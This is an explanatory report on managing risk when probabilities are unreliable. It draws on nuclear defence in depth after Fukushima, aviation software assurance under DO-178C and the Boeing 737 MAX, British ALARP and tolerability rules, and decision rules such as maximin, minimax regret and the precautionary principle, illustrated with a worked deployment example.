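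The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) favored adding protection where probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is weak. Fire analysts, for example, had to guess what share of fires would be large enough, and in the right place, to destroy the cables of two redundant systems. ACRS thought this justified strict fire prevention wherever one fire could destroy both sets of cables. The models omitted smoke, so ACRS suggested that regulators simply require barriers against it. Two years later, the blackout at Maanshan showed that smoke could matter.

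The paper attached to the letter proposed a compromise that would keep the main layers compulsory and use rationalist reasoning to decide the details within them. It predicted that the rationalist view would eventually provide the stronger foundation, once PRA could handle most of what matters. It acknowledged that neither view offers a reliable way to tell when there is enough defence in depth.

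The dispute is about whether anyone can measure what an analysis has left out. ACRS proposed limiting the uncertainty that PRA can quantify, and making the limit strict enough to allow for the uncertainty it can't. But how strict the limit should be depends on the size of that unquantified uncertainty, which nobody knows. This is a good reason to keep the main layers of protection regardless of the calculated risk. It is a weaker reason for any particular extra pump or inspection, because the same argument would justify yet another, as with Hansson's lifeboats.

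### How one wave defeated several layers

The Fukushima Daiichi accident in Japan in March 2011 showed that several layers can depend on the same assumption. An earthquake cut the plant's grid connection. The three operating reactors shut down and emergency diesel generators started at all six units, as designed. About 40 minutes later, a tsunami arrived that was roughly 8 metres higher than the site's protection.

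| Layer | What happened |
|---|---|
| Prevention | The sea flooded the site |
| Safety systems | Units 1 to 5 lost all alternating-current power |
| Accident management | Operators worked in near darkness with few instruments; Units 1, 2 and 3 eventually lost cooling |
| Containment | Hydrogen from damaged fuel exploded and damaged containment structures |
| Outside help | Devastation in the surrounding area appears to have hampered it |

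More generators of the same kind in the same place would have helped little, because the same flood would probably have disabled them too. One generator at Unit 6 kept working, and it was air-cooled. The operators connected it to Unit 5 as well and brought both reactors to a safe shutdown.

In March 2012 the NRC issued order EA-12-049, which required American operators to prepare for losing all alternating-current power and normal access to cooling water at every reactor on a site at once. Operators must cope first with installed equipment, then with portable pumps and generators that they keep on site and protect from external events, and finally with supplies from elsewhere. The industry calls this approach FLEX. The preparations start from the loss of power, so they do not depend on predicting the size of the next earthquake or flood.

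Such protection can also help with dangers its designers did not have in mind. The NRC team that studied arcing faults concluded that the measures taken after Fukushima would probably reduce that risk, since the worst arcing faults also end in a loss of power. The size of the reduction is harder to calculate, because workers have to move and connect the equipment during an emergency. Only one of the two plants in the arcing study included FLEX in its PRA.

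### The cost of stacked conservatism

Errors from pessimistic assumptions multiply, so if three assumptions each overstate a risk threefold, the estimate is 27 times too high, and an operator may spend heavily on a minor danger. ACRS accepted that the traditional approach had kept plants safe, but thought it had sometimes imposed an excessive burden. The attached paper noted that regulators acted more readily on apparent safety gaps than on evidence that a rule was unnecessary.

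When some risk estimates are more pessimistic than others, it can also be hard to tell which danger is worst. The arcing-fault estimates, for example, cannot establish how much more dangerous Plant 2 is than Plant 1, because Plant 2's analysts used a cruder model. When the NRC examined whether debris could block emergency cooling after a pipe break, its staff used PRA to set priorities. They proposed dealing first with breaks of 14 inches or less, which are more likely, and allowing more time for larger ones. This would reduce cost and workers' radiation dose, and it did not require knowing the exact frequency of either size of break.

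Removing conservatism is riskier when the case for doing so depends on the PRA being right. The later estimate of the risk from Plant 2's bus ducts was more than 200 times the estimate from the old method. An operator could have used the old estimate, correctly calculated, to justify fewer inspections of the ducts, which now appear to be the plant's main arcing hazard.

The NRC is now overhauling its rules under President Trump's May 2025 executive order. In March 2026 it adopted Part 53, an optional way to license new reactors. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, in *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), Part 53 keeps a fixed radiation dose limit for design-basis accidents. For other accidents, applicants must show both defence in depth and acceptable results on a broad set of risk measures.

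In July 2026 the NRC proposed a further package of 17 measures, including changes to siting, quality assurance and emergency preparedness, according to Power Magazine. A separate proposal would remove the duty to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". It would leave specific exposure limits unchanged, according to *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (Nuclear News, 2026). A September proposal would grade earthquake requirements by risk and change how the NRC imposes new requirements on existing plants (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). The NRC's chairman said the changes would maintain strong safety margins.

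Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on the congressional subcommittees that oversee the NRC's budget, questioned the combined effect of the revisions in a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). They counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision. Their concern is a serious one for defence in depth because, even if each change adds little calculated risk, the calculations may all omit the same accident, and the changes could then weaken several layers of protection against it.

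Kaptur and Murray also asked what results would lead the NRC to restore a requirement it had dropped. Core damage is far too rare to guide that decision. Near misses are more common, and the NRC used its records of them to estimate the danger from arcing faults. The September proposal would also reduce routine reporting and revise the rules for reporting non-emergency events. If the NRC cuts reports that reveal near misses, it will have less evidence of whether its other changes were safe.

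## Assurance levels in aviation software

Aviation regulators, like nuclear regulators, require layers of protection and do not trust a calculated risk on its own. For software, they use assurance levels instead of calculating the risk. An assurance level specifies how rigorous development must be, based on how severe a failure would be.

### From the aircraft to its software

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies civil aircraft in the United States. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a manufacturer lists what the aircraft's systems do, such as braking or supplying fuel, and asks what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. The manufacturer then puts each of these "failure conditions" into one of five classes. The last column of the table gives the software level for each class.

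| Class | Typical effect | Highest average frequency | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion flight hours | A |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
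| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

A catastrophic condition must also never result from a single failure, however unlikely. Several failures count as one unless the manufacturer can show they are independent. In *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty*, McCormick, Graydon and colleagues describe an airliner with four generator control units mounted close together in its belly. An overflowing galley sink ruined all four.

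For hardware, engineers calculate a failure rate. Suppose an aircraft would crash if a main valve and its backup both failed, and the backup can fail without anybody noticing. The FAA suggests keeping the chance of such a hidden failure below 1 in 1,000, so if the backup fails once in 100,000 hours, mechanics must check it every 100 hours. The main valve can then fail as often as once in a million hours, because the chance of both failing is 1 in 1,000 multiplied by 1 in a million, or 1 in a billion per hour.

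Engineers have no comparable failure rate for a new program, and they cannot test every state of a complex one. The FAA therefore accepts "development assurance", planned work to find and correct mistakes in requirements, design and code. The worse the possible failure, the more of this work the developer must do.

Regulators disagree about whether development assurance is enough when every redundant computer runs the same program. According to Daniels and Tudor, European officials have said they will not accept it as the only protection against losing all flight controls to a shared fault. The officials set out this position in a draft that they never formally issued. The FAA takes a different view.

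### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from a few rough assumptions. According to the FAA, while certifying Concorde in the 1960s they put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours. They guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, so system failures should cause no more than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check this total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total, or one in a billion hours. The FAA adopted the figure in 1982.

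*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives another derivation. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has 100 catastrophic failure conditions and each condition occurs once in a billion hours, the fleet would have about one catastrophe in its lifetime, on average.

Modern fleets are much larger. The 1,000-aircraft fleet described earlier accumulates about 100 million hours. With 100 conditions exactly at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes would be ten. The FAA's verbal definition is stricter, since under it no catastrophic condition should be expected to occur during the life of all aircraft of one type.

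The FAA has kept the one-in-a-billion figure because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record. It says the figure is not a target accident rate and applies only to hazards that engineers can control statistically. A manufacturer that calculates a lower rate can still fail to comply if experience shows that the condition occurs. The single-failure rule and engineering judgement therefore matter at least as much as the calculation.

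### What DO-178C requires

DO-178C is the main standard for airliner software. RTCA, an American standards organisation, and its European counterpart published it in 2011. It lists objectives that developers must meet. For some objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must check it. The counts below come from the software-testing company Rapita Systems, and other counts differ slightly.

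| Level | Objectives | Needing independence | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 0 | None |
| D | 26 | 5 | Planning, records, and tests against the high-level requirements |
| C | 62 | 8 | Checks on detailed requirements and design; tests that run every statement |
| B | 69 | 21 | Tests that take every decision both ways |
| A | 71 | 33 | Tests of each condition within a decision; checks on code added by the compiler |

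Requirements tracing connects each stage of the work to the one before. Suppose that an aircraft must never starve an engine of fuel. A software requirement might then be to open a transfer valve when the tank feeding that engine falls below 500 kilograms. Developers link this requirement to the aircraft-level one, to the lines of code that carry it out and to the tests that check it. A requirement without code is unfinished work, and code without a requirement may do something nobody asked for. (A neural network has no such lines to trace, which is one reason aviation bodies are preparing separate guidance for machine learning.)

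Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise. The strictest kind, required at Level A, is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose that the valve should open if the pump is working and either the tank is low or the pilot asks for fuel. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Pump working | Tank low | Pilot asks | Valve |
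|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Opens |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Stays shut |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Stays shut |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Opens |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the pump, tests 1 and 3 only in the tank, and tests 3 and 4 only in the pilot's request. There are only eight possible combinations, so the saving here is small, but it grows quickly as conditions are added. *DO-178C Structural Coverage Analysis*, from LDRA, another testing company, gives an example of a decision with six conditions, which has 64 combinations but needs only seven tests.

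Rushby points out that MC/DC has benefits beyond testing the code thoroughly. Testers have to derive the tests from the requirements, so they can reach every branch only if the requirements are very detailed. Code that no test reaches may also reveal a function that nobody intended. A mathematical proof used in place of these tests might check the code just as thoroughly without forcing the requirements to be detailed or exposing unintended functions. The developer might not notice the loss, because the standard does not explain the purpose of most of its objectives.

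In *Making the Implicit Explicit*, Holloway, at NASA, tried to reconstruct the missing reasoning. He provisionally placed only 21 of the 71 Level A objectives in the main argument that the software is correct. Another 36 give reasons for confidence in that argument, such as evidence that the tests were thorough, and 14 supply context. He also found that the whole standard rests on the assumption that software which meets its requirements will not make the aircraft unsafe. This holds only if the engineers who wrote the requirements foresaw the dangers. In *Explicate '78*, the final report of the same project, Holloway and Graydon (2018) also stress that DO-178C relies heavily on a separate safety process and on the system requirements it receives.

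### Integrity levels with failure rates attached

IEC 61508, a safety standard for electronic systems, also requires more rigour where the danger is greater. Each of its four safety integrity levels (SILs) has target failure rates. The first column of figures gives the targets for systems that act only in an emergency, and the second gives those for systems in frequent or continuous use.

| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
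|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |

Suppose that a chemical vessel loses cooling once in ten years, has no relief valve, and must not burst more than once in 20,000 years. Its shutdown system must then fail on no more than one demand in 2,000, which falls within SIL 3. The software team follows the methods recommended for SIL 3, and an analyst may be tempted to enter "1 in 2,000" for the software in the risk assessment.

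Critics object that following the recommended methods does not show that a program meets its required failure rate. In *Taking Software Seriously*, Ladkin (2005) argues that nobody has reliably shown a correlation between following a development process and the quality of the product. Ladkin thinks developers should stop claiming extremely low failure rates and instead report what they can measure, especially where mathematical methods have eliminated whole classes of error.

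A defender of IEC 61508 can reply that the rate is a target for the complete device, and that the level only sets how much care the software team should take. This use of the levels is reasonable, but it leaves the software's share of the risk unknown. DO-178C is more explicit and warns safety assessors not to treat a software level as a failure rate, because its drafters had found no prediction method they trusted. An aircraft's calculated risk therefore leaves out software faults, even though they can still occur.

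### Why more checking should mean fewer failures

Level A requires two more objectives and 12 more independent checks than Level B, and the permitted frequency of the failure condition is a hundred times lower. Rushby asks how the added requirements are connected to the lower frequency. The objectives concern whether a program is correct, and there is no obvious way to convert a longer list of checks into a number of failures per hour.

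The accident record suggests that the method works. When Rushby was writing, investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to a software error. Programs that warn pilots of nearby terrain had also nearly eliminated a type of accident that once caused half of all aviation deaths. In 2022, Daniels and Tudor made the narrower claim that they had found no case in which an airliner was destroyed in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B or DO-178C failed to meet its requirements.

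That wording leaves out accidents in which the requirements were unsafe. At Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway. Its software delayed the devices that slow the aircraft because it was required to wait until both main wheel struts were carrying weight. At São Paulo in 2007, another A320 overran after a pilot moved only one of the two thrust levers into reverse, knowing that the other engine's reverser was out of order. Under the requirements, neither reverser could deploy unless both levers were at idle or in reverse.

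Other events were less serious. Pilots of a Boeing 777 regained control after it manoeuvred without their command, and the FAA ordered all operators of the type to install new software, according to Aviation Today (2010). In 2008 an Airbus A330 suddenly pitched near Learmonth in Australia after its software passed on false readings of the angle between the wings and the airflow. Rushby considers this the only accident probably due to software. He traces almost all such failures to flawed requirements and none to programming errors.

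Rushby's answer to his own question builds on the idea that Littlewood applied to Sizewell B's secondary system, the chance that a design has no faults. Call a program "perfect" if it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. More checking cannot directly reveal a failure rate, but it can reasonably increase an assessor's confidence that the program is perfect. A perfect program never fails, so:

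chance of failure ≤ chance that the program is imperfect × chance that it fails if imperfect

British nuclear regulators in effect assume that a program is faulty and use testing to reduce the probability that it will fail. Aviation regulators assume that a faulty program will fail, and rely on development assurance to reduce the probability that the program is faulty. Confidence that a program has no faults has an advantage over a low failure rate, because the risk does not grow with use. If a program has a 1 in 100 chance of being faulty, the chance that it will ever cause a safety failure is at most 1 in 100, even over a billion hours.

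It is difficult to justify a value for the first factor, the chance that the software is imperfect. If the absence of crashes supported a failure rate below one in a billion hours, the chance of imperfection at Level A might be equally small. Rushby doubts this, because recorded incidents suggest a rate nearer one in 10 million hours, or worse. He suggests that extensive testing of the whole aircraft may ensure that even an imperfect program fails less than once in 1,000 hours. Development assurance would then only need to reduce the chance of imperfection to one in 10,000.

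Even that may be too optimistic. If only one program in 10,000 had a dangerous fault, incidents on several aircraft types would be surprising unless there were tens of thousands of certified programs. The incidents would be less surprising if one program in 100 were imperfect and failed once in 100,000 hours, which gives the same overall rate. Fault counts also suggest that one in 10,000 is too low. The best project that Ladkin cites, a smart-card system of 100,000 lines, had 0.04 known faults per 1,000 lines, or about four in all. An aircraft program with four faults could have a one in 10,000 chance of being dangerous only if about one fault in 40,000 mattered for safety.

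At the same fault density, a smaller program is more likely to contain no faults, and the chance is about 96 per cent for a program of 1,000 lines. This supports Rushby's suggestion of adding a simple monitor that checks a few safety requirements while the main program runs. If the program violates any of them, the monitor signals other systems to ignore the program's output. Designers can sometimes pair a Level C program with a Level A monitor instead of developing the whole program to Level A. The monitor's own requirements must be correct, and a false alarm can shut down a working program.

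Nobody knows how much of aviation software's good record is due to DO-178C. Rushby lists other possible causes, including thorough accident investigations, slow changes in aircraft design and the long experience of a few companies. Company employees whom the FAA has approved to act for it do much of the checking, and they know their systems well. He worried that these advantages were weakening as manufacturers outsourced software to firms with less experience and supervised them less closely.

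### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had a function called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. It acted when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. On 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, false readings from one sensor triggered it repeatedly, and the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people. Daniels and Tudor note that the software did what its requirements specified.

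Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, the middle of the five classes. It assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct the stabiliser movement, as they would for other faults that move the stabiliser. The rule against single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions, so this classification allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. If Boeing had classed the condition as catastrophic, it could not have used a single sensor, however reliable.

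The function also became more powerful during development. Engineers first intended it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, and it required a high acceleration reading as well as the sensor reading. They later extended it to low speeds, removed the acceleration condition and raised the stabiliser's largest single movement from about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The function's classification for normal flight remained "major". After a change like this, a manufacturer should reconsider how much time and strength pilots need to recover, even if the new code is correct.

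American accident investigators reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested its assumption about pilots in a simulator but had not simulated a failed sensor. The test pilots therefore did not face the additional warnings that a false reading would set off, some of which pointed to other problems. A congressional investigation later found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

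Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, to act only once for each high reading and to leave pilots enough control to overcome it. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Among other things, it requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and it tightens supervision of the company employees who do certification work for the agency.

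The FAA's 2024 guidance implements a further instruction in the Act, on documenting failures and the time pilots need to respond. A manufacturer that relies on pilots to respond to a failure should now verify that the system gives a warning, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. Complex cases may need simulator or flight tests. If pilots cannot cope, the manufacturer must change the system or the task. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), an FAA rule issued the same month, also standardised how manufacturers assess flight controls and other systems.

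These checks should expose an assumption as weak as the one behind MCAS, but they do not quantify the chance that it is wrong. The FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of a pilot's error. Once specialists judge a pilot's response to be reasonable, the analysis treats it as successful. If they are wrong, engineers may classify a catastrophic failure condition as major, which makes the permitted frequency 10,000 times too high.

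## Deciding what risk is acceptable without reliable probabilities

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours works only for failures whose frequency engineers can calculate. British regulators apply a broader framework to hazards, whether or not they can be quantified. Decision theorists have devised rules for choosing between options when probabilities are vague, though different rules can lead to different choices.

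### Unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable risks

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three regions in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). An activity with an unacceptable risk must change or stop whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. Broadly acceptable risks are comparable to those that people treat as trivial in daily life, and regulators do not usually require further action to reduce them. Between the two are tolerable risks, which people put up with for a benefit such as employment or electricity. People expect those risks to be properly assessed, kept as low as reasonably practicable and reviewed periodically.

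| Risk | Yearly chance | Region |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker | above 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable |
| Death of a member of the public from an imposed risk | above 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable |
| One accident at a major industrial site killing 50 or more people | above 1 in 5,000 | Unacceptable |
| Death of any individual | below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

The 1 in 5,000 figure comes from studies of the industrial plants on Canvey Island, on the Thames. After improvements, ministers judged the danger to people living there just tolerable.

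These limits are guidelines, and they seldom decide a case. In 1999–2000 about one construction worker in 21,000 died at work, a rate far below the limit for workers. Gas accidents killed about one person in 1.5 million a year, below the broadly acceptable line. HSE still took action against landlords who skipped safety checks, because their tenants faced a higher risk than average.

### How far the duty to reduce risk extends

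A tolerable risk differs from an acceptable one. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses British nuclear sites, describes a tolerable risk in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) as one to keep under review and reduce further where possible. British law requires operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing them until any further reduction would take effort or expense grossly disproportionate to the gain. The test comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine. In the judgment, as the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) quotes it, the owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it.

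This duty applies in all three regions. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* points out that a risk can be unacceptable even after the operator has done everything reasonably practicable, and that a worthwhile improvement can remain undone even when the risk is broadly acceptable.

The courts have never defined "gross", and HSE has no formula for it. HSE's nuclear inspectors start from figures given to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. Under these figures, the costs of a safety measure can be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones before they count as grossly disproportionate.

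Suppose a machine guard would last 20 years and cut the yearly chance of death for each of 20 workers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. Over its life, it would prevent an average of 0.036 deaths. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million, so the guard's benefit is worth about £36,000. If the employer must spend up to three times the benefit, it has to fit the guard if it costs less than £108,000 but can refuse if it costs £500,000. Being short of money is not a valid reason to refuse.

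If nobody knows the present risk to within a factor of 50, the guard's value is equally uncertain. That uncertainty matters far more than whether the multiplier is two or ten. ONR therefore treats ALARP as mainly a qualitative judgement, based on what more the operator could do and why it should not do it. A cost-benefit calculation can support that judgement but is never enough by itself.

The test is also under legal and political pressure. In 2011 a judge in Britain's highest court called it "an unjustified gloss" on the wording of the statute (Nail, *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, 2025). The UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* acknowledges that nuclear companies sometimes struggle to interpret the duty and to show they have met it. In its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce blamed an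 overly conservative culture and recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define how much risk is tolerable. In March 2026 the government supported all 47 recommendations (39 Essex Chambers, *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?*, 2026). It plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, and appointed a panel to examine how the nuclear industry applies the three regions.

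How much risk to tolerate is partly a question of values, which is a good reason for elected ministers to decide. But those ministers also want new reactors, so they have an interest in tolerating more risk. Defining the multiplier in law could make it more predictable, but it would not help anyone estimate the benefit of preventing an accident whose probability is unknown.

### What regulators advise when the numbers are weak

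HSE expects employers to follow established good practice regardless of any risk estimate. For example, if good practice calls for a guard over moving parts, the guard must be in place however briefly the machine runs. Regulators also use good practice to place an unmeasured risk in one of the three regions. When a nuclear plant clearly satisfies one of ONR's engineering principles, ONR treats the risk on that point as equivalent to broadly acceptable.

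Relying on good practice works when many people have used a precaution in similar circumstances and know how well it performs, but a new kind of hazard has no such history. For novel risks, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation regards good practice as only a starting point and expects a more detailed argument. The operator should begin with the safest option and justify any move away from it.

The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. An operator must adopt a precaution unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the safety benefit, so a lack of evidence favours the precaution. This rule needs no probability, but it doesn't determine whether the activity should go ahead at all. Regulators sometimes decide that based on the nature of the hazard. Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, in 1967 because exposure was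 so hard to control. HSE also said it would not license a reactor of the type used at Chernobyl, because a loss of cooling water could speed up the nuclear reaction.

When the likelihood of harm is very uncertain, HSE may consider only the consequences. It builds credible scenarios, ranging from the most likely serious accident to the worst possible one, and sets controls as if the chosen scenario were real. For example, it may assume that a suspected carcinogen does cause cancer. It sets stricter controls when the uncertainty is greater.

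Pessimistic assumptions can make a plant less safe. Suppose an analyst assumes that every severe reactor accident destroys the containment building. A filter on the building's vent would look useless, although it could prevent much of the harm in a milder accident. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) therefore prefers realistic estimates in some cases, with further calculations to check whether slightly worse conditions would cause a much worse accident. ONR does not use numerical risk estimates for deliberate attacks, because attackers adapt.

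### One decision under several rules

Good practice and caution narrow the options, but someone may still have to choose between options with different benefits and dangers. Suppose a company can deploy a new system fully, deploy it with restrictions, or not deploy it. The company receives the benefit of its chosen option whether or not a suspected hazard is real, and also suffers that option's loss if the hazard is real. All the figures are invented and in the same units.

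| Option | Benefit | Loss if the hazard is real | Result if it is not real | Result if it is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | 10 | 1,000 | 10 | −990 |
| Restricted deployment | 6 | 100 | 6 | −94 |
| No deployment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A panel of experts puts the probability that the hazard is real between 0.001 and 0.05, and one analyst's best estimate is 0.002.

**Expected value** is the sum of each result's value multiplied by its probability. With probability p, full deployment is worth 10 − 1,000p on average and restricted deployment is worth 6 − 100p. At the analyst's estimate, these come to 8 and 5.8.

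**Maximin** ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst result is least bad.

**Worst expected value** is an option's lowest average result across the range of probabilities. Here the lowest always occurs at a probability of 0.05, where full deployment averages −40 and restricted deployment averages 1.

**Minimax regret** means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret at a given probability is the expected value the company would lose by choosing it instead of the best option. At a probability of 0.001, full deployment is best and is worth 9. Restricted deployment is worth 5.9, so its regret is 3.1, and no deployment has a regret of 9. At 0.05, restricted deployment is best and full deployment has a regret of 41.

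| Rule | Full | Restricted | None | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value at 0.002 | 8 | 5.8 | 0 | Full |
| Maximin: worst result | −990 | −94 | 0 | None |
| Worst expected value | −40 | 1 | 0 | Restricted |
| Minimax regret: largest regret | 41 | 3.1 | 9 | Restricted |

Expected value favours full deployment because the analyst's estimate is near the bottom of the range. Full deployment has a higher expected value than restricted deployment only if the probability is below 4/900, or about 1 in 225. The analyst's estimate is 1 in 500, so the choice changes if that estimate is too low by a factor of 2.25 or more. Worst expected value and minimax regret both favour restriction because restriction gives up at most 3.1 when the hazard is unlikely and avoids an expected loss of 40 when it is likely. Maximin rejects restriction because it compares −94 with 0 and ignores how unlikely the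 −94 is.

All of these rules still require judgement. Worst expected value depends on the top of the range, which is often a guess. If the experts had put the top at 0.07, restricted deployment would be worth −1 in the worst case and, under the rule, no deployment would be the better choice.

Minimax regret is less sensitive to that guess, and still leads to restriction until the top of the range reaches 0.15. But the company must decide whether to calculate regret from expected values, as here, or from actual results. Using actual results, the largest regrets are 990, 94 and 10, which leads to no deployment.

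Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the answer. Suppose the company considers a reckless fourth option with a benefit of 65 and a loss of 5,000 if the hazard is real. At a probability of 0.001, this option is worth 60, which raises the largest regret to 51 for full deployment, 54.1 for restricted deployment and 60 for no deployment. The reckless option's own largest regret is 186. Minimax regret now selects full deployment, although the original three options have not changed.

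### Choosing an option that works across the range

In robust decision making, a method developed largely at the RAND Corporation, analysts start with the options and test each one against many plausible futures to find where it fails. They look for an option that does acceptably well in most of those futures and try to correct its weaknesses. In the example, full deployment does more harm than good if the probability is above 0.01, while restricted deployment does so only above 0.06. Restricted deployment is therefore better than doing nothing across the experts' whole range.

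These break-even points are useful because the company can calculate them without knowing the probability. The experts then have to judge only whether the hazard is more or less likely than 1 in 225, which is easier than agreeing on a figure. But the calculation still depends on the size of the loss. If full deployment could cause a loss of 10,000, it would be better than restriction only if the probability were below about 1 in 2,500. The experts' lowest estimate is higher than that, so full deployment would be the wrong choice at every probability they consider plausible.

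### Comparing a new system with an old one

Another approach is to require a new system to be at least as safe as one that people already accept. ONR requires a new reactor design to be no less safe than a comparable plant already operating or under construction anywhere in the world. An assessor may be able to see that one design has an extra cooling system without knowing how often either design would melt down.

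The comparison is weakest for new parts of the design. A novel control system may have no counterpart in the older plant, and it usually has the least evidence behind it. People may also have accepted the older plant only because replacing it would be expensive, which is a poor reason to build another like it.

Some standards allow a broader comparison, called "globally at least equivalent". Ziosi and colleagues explain that an organisation may then accept one risk if it has reduced others by at least as much. The comparison is fairly simple when both risks are of deaths on the same railway. Deciding how many prevented cyberattacks would make up for a greater chance of an epidemic is much harder, and requires estimates of both. The people who face the new risk may also differ from those who benefit from the reduction.

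### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known response to missing probabilities. Under the moderate version adopted by a United Nations conference in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage. HSE applies the principle more widely, but only when there is good reason to think that serious harm could happen, from evidence or a plausible explanation of how it would occur, and the uncertainty is too great for an ordinary risk assessment.

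Stronger versions of the precautionary principle forbid an activity until somebody proves it safe. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that such a rule would forbid every option, because inaction and regulation carry risks too. For example, banning a solvent may lead factories to use a more dangerous one. Keeping a new medicine off the market may prevent side effects but leave patients to die of the disease it treats.

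This difficulty does not show in the worked example because the example assumes that not deploying causes no loss. If staying with an older system could cause a loss of 100, the worst result of not deploying would be −100, and maximin would select restriction, whose worst result is −94.

Defenders of the principle reply that it should apply only to severe or irreversible harm. This answers much of the objection, because most options do not threaten a catastrophe. In the example, suppose the company could recover from a loss of 100 but not from one of 1,000. The limited principle rules out full deployment, and the company can weigh restricted deployment against none in the usual way. Limiting the principle does not help when both action and inaction could be catastrophic. A government deciding whether to cool the climate by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere might face irreversible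 harm either way, and would have to compare the dangers.

In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein considers maximin a bad rule for regulation in general, because it can give up large benefits to avoid a remote danger, but attractive in four situations. In the first two, the worst outcome is either reasonably likely or so bad that even a small probability justifies preventing it, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis might reach the same conclusion. The third is when extreme outcomes are much more likely than a normal distribution would suggest. The fourth is Knightian uncertainty, when nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. Sunstein warns that in the last two situations, eliminating the danger may still be a mistake if it costs a great deal or gives up very large gains.

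By this standard, maximin is hard to justify for the company, because the experts can defend an upper limit of 0.05 and restriction is worthwhile at that probability. The case for maximin would be stronger if the experts could not rule out a probability well above 0.06 and if losing the benefit of 6 mattered little. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, proposed similar conditions in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He added that the feared outcome must be realistic, so that a merely imaginable disaster cannot decide the matter.

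Maximin also requires a list of possible outcomes. If the list is incomplete, as Carpenter and colleagues argue it is for advanced AI, the worst outcome on it may not be the worst possible. An option may then look safest only because people have studied it least and missed its worst outcomes.

### Marginal risk

Some organisations defend a dangerous activity by arguing that others would create the same hazard anyway. They ask regulators to consider only marginal risk, which is the risk their own decision adds. Some AI developers use this argument in their safety policies. The argument can be sound. For example, if a dangerous recipe is already in every public library, removing it from one bookshop will prevent little harm.

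The argument can also lead to a result that nobody wants. Suppose two companies are each considering full deployment of the system in the worked example, and the probability that the hazard is real is 0.05. If it is real, the loss is 1,000 whether one company deploys or both do. Each expects the other to go ahead, so each correctly calculates that its own deployment adds a benefit of 10 and no extra loss. Both deploy, gaining 20 between them and causing an expected loss of 50 that they would have avoided if neither had deployed.

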